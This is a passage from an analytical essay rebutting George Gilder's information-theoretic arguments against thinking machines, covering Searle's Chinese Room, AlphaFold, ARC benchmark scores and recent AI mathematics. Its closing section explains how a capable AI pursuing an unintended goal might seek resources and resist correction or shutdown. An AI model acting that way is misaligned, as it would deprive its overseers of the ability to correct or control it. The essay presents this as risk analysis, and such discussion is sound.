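| Carrier | Silicon chip | DNA molecule |
| Message | Software | Genetic sequence |
| Author | Programmer | Designer |

Gilder infers from the message in biology that it has an author, though nobody has seen one. Computers have known authors, so his argument about them is that a machine can never become an author itself.

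Gilder uses almost the same words about information and its material carriers to argue for intelligent design and against strong AI. In 2006 he wrote that no knowledge of a computer's materials could yield "any information whatsoever about the actual content of its computations". By the time he wrote *Gaming AI*, he was accusing computer science of the "materialist superstition". Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* quotes page 35 of that book, where he says that someone without the source code could know "the location and condition of every molecule in a computer" and still not learn what it holds or does.

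The later version is a much stronger claim, and it is false as stated. A list of a chip's materials leaves out the program, but the condition of every molecule includes the electric charges that store it. Engineers regularly work out what software does from its stored instructions when they don't have the source code.

Gilder's case is stronger if he means only that such knowledge does not bring understanding by itself. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip running games such as *Donkey Kong*. Although they could record every transistor, the methods failed to explain how the chip processed information. Yet the simulation came from photographs of a real chip, so the physical layout was enough to recover what the chip does.

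The passage in *Gaming AI* has another problem as an argument against thinking machines. Gilder also applies it to a worm's nervous system and the human brain, saying that someone who mapped all the links would still not understand the messages. Brains do go with minds, so if the point is equally true of them, it cannot show that computers lack minds.

Functionalists share Gilder's premise that a message is independent of its carrier, but they conclude that a machine could have a mind. They define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing and avoidance. Different materials, including silicon, could play that role. Gilder himself wrote that Alan Turing's idealized computer could consist of anything "from beach sand to Buckyballs", because its essence is an "architecture of ideas". A functionalist only has to add that a mind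 is such an architecture too. Dembski's essay in First Things connects the idea to Turing's grief for his school friend Christopher Morcom, since a person who is software might survive the body's death.

Functionalism has serious difficulties, above all in explaining why pain feels like anything, but the independence of message and carrier can't refute it. If minds are independent of their carriers in the same way, they can run on silicon. If they instead need living neurons, Gilder's comparison of minds with messages fails where his argument depends on it. He avoids this choice by ranking mind above information altogether, a claim he bases on the hierarchy and not on Shannon's information theory.

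### Telecosm and *Are We Spiritual Machines?*

The campaign against Darwin and the dispute over thinking machines came together at Gilder's Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, an article for Mind Matters, Dembski recalled moderating a discussion there of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The philosopher John Searle also attended, and the computer scientist Bill Joy later said his alarm about technology began with a conversation with Kurzweil and Searle in the hotel bar. Dembski wrote up his response for First Things, and a shortened version appeared in the Discovery Institute's 2002 book, along with Kurzweil's replies to each of his critics. Jay Richards, a philosopher at the Institute, edited the book and wrote its introduction with Gilder.

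Dembski's main argument in the essay depends on his definition of a machine as a system whose physical parts and their motions "entirely characterize" it. Under this definition, God could not make his presence known to a machine by changing its state, because it would then no longer be a machine. But a computer that receives a signal from outside is still a computer, and it isn't clear why a signal from God should be different.

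The biochemist Michael Denton objected that organisms are not like machines. Engineers assemble a machine from finished parts, whereas the parts of an organism shape one another, as when a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Kurzweil replied that engineers could borrow the methods of biology. He made the same point in the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), saying that nothing in biological systems is beyond the reach of nonbiological ones. Denton's objection is hard to reconcile with Gilder's picture of the cell as a processor running a program. Yet Gilder went further than Denton on proteins, writing in 2006 that their synthesis and folding "cannot even in principle be modeled on a computer". Mind Matters now lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, among the triumphs of AI. AlphaFold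 predicts the finished shape and not each step of the folding, but that is still much more than Gilder thought possible.

Richards preferred to argue from freedom. In the 2002 chat he said that people experience free choice directly, and that it is hard to see how a machine governed by algorithms could have it. He also remarked that determinism and predictability differ, and Kurzweil agreed. Gilder missed this distinction when he argued that anything determined by physical causes is not information.

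### The premise that both conclusions need

Dembski came closest to saying how intelligent design bears on strong AI. *The Primacy of the First Person*, his follow-up to the book, broke Kurzweil's case into seven steps. The first three, on evolution, are that material causes produced human beings, that natural selection was the key, and that programmers can imitate it. The other four concern brains and computers. Dembski held that Kurzweil's project loses support "to the degree that intelligent design proves successful", but he also tried to show that the project was suspect even if intelligent design failed.

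He was right to separate the two, though he still made the connection too strong. If natural selection produced minds, then minds can come from matter, which is one reason to think engineers might produce them too. Refuting Darwin would remove that reason, but engineers might still succeed, just as people learned to build aircraft without first settling how birds acquired wings.

For the last four steps, Dembski used a different argument. He wrote that even if each state of a brain matched a state of a computer, the match would not explain thought, just as a dictionary matching spoken words to written ones does not explain communication. Even a committed Darwinian could make this objection, and it is fair against anyone who treats the matching as a complete theory of mind.

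Several critics of strong AI accept Darwin. Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest, and that running a program is not enough. In a later exchange, he and Kurzweil disagreed about whether this was an unjustified "biology-centric view of consciousness", but neither appealed to a designer. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, a chapter in the Institute's own book, the biologist Thomas Ray rejected Kurzweil's plan to copy human brains into computers, but thought a different, digital kind of intelligence might evolve there.

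Intelligent design does not rule out strong AI either. On Gilder's account, an intelligence wrote the genetic program that builds human brains, so some designed things already have minds. A design theorist could therefore expect, without contradiction, that people will one day design things with minds too. In the 2002 chat, Richards allowed that good evidence of an AI acting freely in 2059 would be good reason to credit it with real intelligence. Dembski admitted that Kurzweil's forecast might come true and leave him "terribly disappointed".

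By 2019 Richards was putting more weight on materialism. Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019) reports him saying that materialists have reason to worry about computers taking over, while people who know they are more than machines need not fear being replaced by them. This reassurance does not follow, because a computer with no inner life could still take someone's job, or a government's power, if it performed well enough.

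Gilder's two conclusions follow if he adds the premise that no arrangement of lower levels can produce a mind. In that case, evolution could not have made minds out of chemistry, and programmers could not make them out of code. But each conclusion follows directly from the premise, so the case against Darwin adds nothing to the case against AI.

Gilder defends the premise only briefly. He imagines a molecular biologist objecting that DNA generates minds all the time by directing the growth of brains. He answers that the central dogma of intelligent design forbids "upstream influence", but this restates the premise. The biologist's objection is a good one, because a fertilized egg has no thoughts, the child who grows from it does, and no one has observed a mind arrive from elsewhere. Gilder also weakens his position a few paragraphs earlier, where he finds it plausible that "intelligence is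 part of the natural world and arises in many different ways". He does not explain why it could not also arise in a computer.

The claim that information always comes from a mind also raises the question of where the designer's information came from. A designer who planned the genetic code presumably knew a great deal. If that knowledge is information, it must come from an earlier mind, whose knowledge must come from a still earlier one, and so on without end. Gilder could stop the regress by allowing one mind whose information had no author, but then information would not always need a preceding intelligence. He could also hold, as many theologians have, that God's knowledge is not made up of separate pieces of information, a position that is coherent but has no support in information theory.

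## Why Gilder says computers cannot think, and how the argument has fared

When Gilder writes about AI, he relies on two arguments about machines and mostly leaves aside the origin of life. In interviews about his 2018 book *Life After Google*, he argued that creativity consists of surprises and that machines cannot produce them. In *Gaming AI* (2020), he also argued that symbols mean nothing without an interpretant, his term for the mind that connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. He used both arguments to predict what computers will never do, and events have since tested several of those predictions.

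### The argument from surprise

"Machines can't be minds," Gilder told The Wall Street Journal in 2018, in an interview that Econlib quotes at length. "Information theory shows that." He explained why most fully that August, in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). His reasoning runs:

1. Information, as Claude Shannon defined it, is surprise.
2. Human creativity consists in producing surprises.
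3. Machines are deterministic, so "a surprise in a machine is a breakdown".
4. Machines therefore cannot be creative, and so they cannot think.

The third premise uses "surprise" in two senses. One is unexpected behavior, which nobody wants from a car's brakes. The other is information the user didn't already have. Someone who asks a computer for the millionth digit of pi wants the second kind, and gets it because the machine works exactly as designed.

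Alan Turing answered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people who deny this assume that knowing a fact means instantly knowing all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict the next output from the earlier ones. The program determined every output, but an observer could not foresee it. Gilder overlooks this difference between what is determined and what is predictable, as he did in his argument against Darwin.

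Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He pointed out that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a machine, a book or another person.

Gilder's favorite example, the board game Go, provides a counterexample. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that some commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand. For someone expecting human play, that is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits of surprise. The program was working properly, and it won the game.

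Gilder told the Hoover Institution that programmers fake creativity by adding randomness, and that "randomness is minus information". That is true of noise on a telephone line, which destroys part of the caller's message. But in the same answer he equated information with Shannon's entropy, which is highest for a completely random source. Random changes can also be useful when a process such as natural selection tests the results and keeps the good ones.

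The argument also assumes what it needs to prove. If materialism is true and physical laws fix everything a brain does, then by the third premise a composer's surprising new melody would be a malfunction. If some events in the brain are random instead, Gilder holds that they only subtract information. He therefore has to attribute human creativity to something neither determined nor random, such as a free, nonphysical mind. Materialists deny that any such thing exists, so the argument can persuade only people who already reject materialism.

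### The argument from interpretation

Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* uses a carton of eggs as an illustration. Someone looks at the eggs and thinks "12", but the numeral is not the eggs, and only a mind connects the two. Gilder compares the numeral to a map and the eggs to the territory. He writes that if programmers ignore the gap between them, it "fills up with noise", including bias and hidden assumptions.

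In Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?*, Gilder says that Go misleads people about AI because in Go "there's no difference between the symbol and the object". A black stone stands for nothing beyond the board, so a program can play by tracking the stones alone. Outside Go, human minds have to apply the symbols to reality. But in a passage of *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters quotes, Gilder says that Go also needs an interpretant, because without one "there is no winning or losing".

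Gilder claims that a computer cannot reliably connect symbols with things in the world, which would limit what it can do. He also claims that nothing means anything *to* a computer, however well it performs.

In a 2021 interview for Raging Capital Ventures' *An Entrepreneur's Perspective*, Gilder said that Charles Sanders Peirce, Turing and John Searle had each proved that shuffling symbols has little or nothing to do with intelligence or meaning. Peirce is doubtful support for this claim. He used "interpretant" for the effect that a sign produces, and he told a correspondent in 1908 that he had mentioned an effect "upon a person" only because he despaired of making his broader idea understood. Gilder is wrong to cite Turing. He says that a human mind links symbols to objects, and that Turing called this mind an "oracle" that "cannot be a machine". But Turing's oracle of 1939 was an imaginary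 device for answering questions that no ordinary computer can, not a human mind, and in 1950 he defended the idea of thinking machines.

Searle's argument does help Gilder. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book in English and baskets of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching the shapes and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

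Critics made three main replies:

- **The systems reply** is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. His critics say that a second understanding, separate from his own, might then exist in the same head.
- **The robot reply** is that a program connected to cameras and arms would attach its symbols to real objects. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the person in the room as more meaningless symbols.
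- **The brain simulator reply** is that a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that water pipes could copy the same pattern without understanding anything. But a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, and a brain full of them does.

Searle's thought experiment is strong evidence that good answers do not prove understanding. It is weaker evidence that no program could understand, because it relies on our intuitions about a system far larger and stranger than a person with a rule book. It also does not support Gilder's case against materialism, since Searle thought understanding is a biological product of the brain.

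Gilder's version also risks an infinite regress. If every symbol needs a separate mind to interpret it, the signals in a brain need one too, and so do any symbols that this inner mind uses. Gilder can stop the regress by saying that minds grasp meaning directly. He would then have to explain how they do it and why a machine could not, and calling the mind an interpretant explains neither.

The claim about performance is easier to test. In 2023 Google DeepMind demonstrated RT-2, a robot controlled by a model trained on both web text and recordings of robots at work. Told to pick up the extinct animal from a table of objects, it chose a toy dinosaur. People had built the robot and written the text it learned from, but nobody interpreted the instruction for it. Language models that use software tools also connect words with things when they book a seat on a real flight. These examples contradict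 Gilder's claim that only a human mind can connect a word with its object, although Searle could still say that the robot understands nothing.

### Protein folding

Researchers have directly tested Gilder's 2006 claim that no computer could model protein synthesis or folding, even in principle. The two problems in folding are to predict a protein's finished shape from its amino acid sequence and to simulate the movements by which the chain reaches that shape.

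AlphaFold addresses the first problem. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and from comparisons of related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. Researchers test such programs in a contest on proteins whose structures have not yet been published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, a ten-billionth of a meter, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) credits it in the introduction with solving a fifty-year grand challenge. Demis Hassabis has an interest in that claim because he runs DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, but the Nobel committee also recognized the work, awarding him and his colleague John Jumper half of the 2024 chemistry prize.

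Physicists and chemists simulate the folding itself by calculating the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly, and repeating. Each step covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so a millisecond of folding takes hundreds of billions of steps. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a specially built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. The simulated chains repeatedly folded into the shapes measured in laboratories.

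Gilder was also wrong about protein synthesis. In 2005, a year before his essay, Kevin Sanbonmatsu and colleagues at Los Alamos used a model of about 2.6 million atoms to simulate one step of it, in which an RNA molecule delivers an amino acid to the cell's protein-making machinery. Simulating the complete synthesis and folding of a large protein in this detail still takes far too much computing power, but that is a practical limit rather than one of principle.

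Mind Matters' *If AlphaFold Is a Product of Design, Maybe Our Bodies Are Too* (2020) quotes Gilder calling AlphaFold the most significant biotech invention since CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He credited the first version with 33 correct structures out of 40. DeepMind's own paper in Nature made a more modest claim, reporting high accuracy on 24 of the 43 hardest targets, against 14 for the next best method. Gilder's enthusiasm is hard to reconcile with the 2006 essay. It is also hard to square with his warning about maps and territories, because proteins are physical objects and AlphaFold's maps of them proved accurate.

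### The 2026 review and the ARC tests

Gilder's view of machine intelligence has changed little, but he has remained optimistic about computers as tools. According to Mind Matters, he predicted at the 2025 meeting of his COSM conference that wafer-scale computing, which makes a single processor from a whole disc of silicon, would have as much impact as the smartphone.

Gilder (2026), in *Freedom and the Future*, reviewed Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends* for the summer issue of the Claremont Review of Books. He drew on Frey to describe the ARC test, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids changing according to an unstated rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gilder reported that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their ARC scores "remained close to zero", with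 GPT-4 at around 5%. He took this as a sign that machines lack the creativity that new skills require.

The figures were roughly right for language models working alone, but other programs were doing much better. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced a record of 39% in June 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%, so the figures were about eighteen months out of date when Gilder's review appeared.

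Chollet's foundation has since released two harder versions:

| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (2025 competition winner) | 91.25% (2026 competition winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

People find the first two versions fairly easy. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, and each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained volunteers. The 2026 competition results are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

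The third version consists of small video games with no stated rules or goals. Language models did score "close to zero" on it in the spring of 2026, when the blogger ddxgz relayed the GPT-5.5 score, but Gilder's figures were for the original puzzles. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own setup.

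The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, does not solve the puzzles, so Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in attributing the higher score to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model did far better when it could keep its previous reasoning. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special setup to score 100%, a result that TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports alongside users' complaints about the model's errors. A high ARC score rules out the inability that Gilder described, though it does not show that a model is reliable at everything.

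Parts of the review closely follow the 2006 essay. In both, Gilder contrasts Newton's "massy" particles with "quantum information", and the cell as a "simple lump of protoplasm" with the cell as a "synthesizer of proteins at supercomputer speeds". In 2006 he predicted that knowledge of chemistry and physics would not yield "the slightest insight" into the origins of life, computation, consciousness, intelligence or economic growth. In 2026 he repeated the list, added biology to the sciences and changed "will yield" to "has yielded".

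The new tense turns a forecast into a claim about the past twenty years of science, and that claim is wrong. Physicists' understanding of semiconductors made modern computers possible, as Gilder described at length in *Microcosm*. Neuroscientists have not explained why consciousness exists, but they know a good deal about which kinds of brain damage and which drugs remove it.

### Mathematics and creativity

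In the 2021 interview, Gilder said that in games, software and mathematics "the symbols are the territory". On that view, a computer can succeed at mathematics without an interpretant, so its successes do not count against his argument from interpretation, but they do count against his argument from surprise, because mathematicians are often creative and nobody regards a new theorem as a breakdown.

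OpenAI's staff reported in July 2026 that their GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

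A theorem that OpenAI proved on November 24 is an even clearer test. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and engineers use it in devices such as phones and medical scanners. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points, and experts had widely believed that no method could do better. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026), Andreas Maier describes the November proof that, in the standard linear-circuit model of such calculations, the number of steps needed is about *n*√(log *n*). For a million data points, ignoring constants, that means some 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. The constants may matter a great deal in practice, so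 phones won't necessarily get faster.

According to Maier, a computer has checked the proof line by line in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The result was therefore both surprising and verifiably correct, a combination that Gilder's third premise excludes. In 2023 remarks that Mind Matters reproduced, Gilder had called ChatGPT "a consensus engine" that could only project past patterns into the future, but the consensus among experts was that *n* log *n* could not be beaten.

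Gilder could reply that people chose the problems, built the models and wrote the mathematics that the models learned from. That is true, but human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors and often work on other people's problems. He also warned in 2023 that people might "worship" AI and defer to it. That concern is reasonable and does not depend on any theory of mind.

These results refute claims about what computers can do. They cannot show that a computer is conscious, or that a theorem means anything to it, because a proof is equally valid whether or not anyone was aware of finding it. Gilder told the Hoover Institution that "consciousness produces thinking". If he means that thinking requires consciousness by definition, no test score could prove him wrong, but we also could not infer from the definition which problems an unconscious machine can solve.

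### Why consciousness matters little to superintelligence

Gilder dismisses fears of superintelligence because he does not believe a machine can have a mind. He said the technologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 2017 to discuss the dangers of AI "forgot Gödel", whose theorem he thinks proves that every machine depends on a mind outside it. In a 2020 Mind Matters interview, *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, he called the hope that machines will design ever better machines "a religion of the nerds" and the materialist superstition. He said AI can do only "jobs that human beings define" and poses no threat to human minds "or even jobs for that matter".

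But the usual fears concern what machines might do, whether or not they have experiences. In *Gaming AI*, Gilder quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, who in 1965 defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

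The danger arises if such a machine pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. More computing power and money would help a machine achieve most goals, and being switched off would hinder it. A machine that plans well enough could therefore resist correction without resentment or fear of death. None of this requires consciousness. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol even though, on Gilder's account, it did not know that it was playing a game.

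Gilder's claims about performance would be relevant if they were true, because a machine that could never invent anything could not set off Good's chain of improvements. In the 2020 interview he also said that all computers are "ultimately application specific". Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the graph theory conjecture, also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Gilder often adds that a human brain runs on 12 to 14 watts while the internet needs gigawatts. The brain is very efficient, but a power plant could supply the extra electricity that computers need.

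People who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous have better arguments. They can argue that progress will slow before machines surpass people at everything, or that engineers will learn to control the machines they build. Both are claims about technology, and either could turn out to be false even if machines are never conscious.
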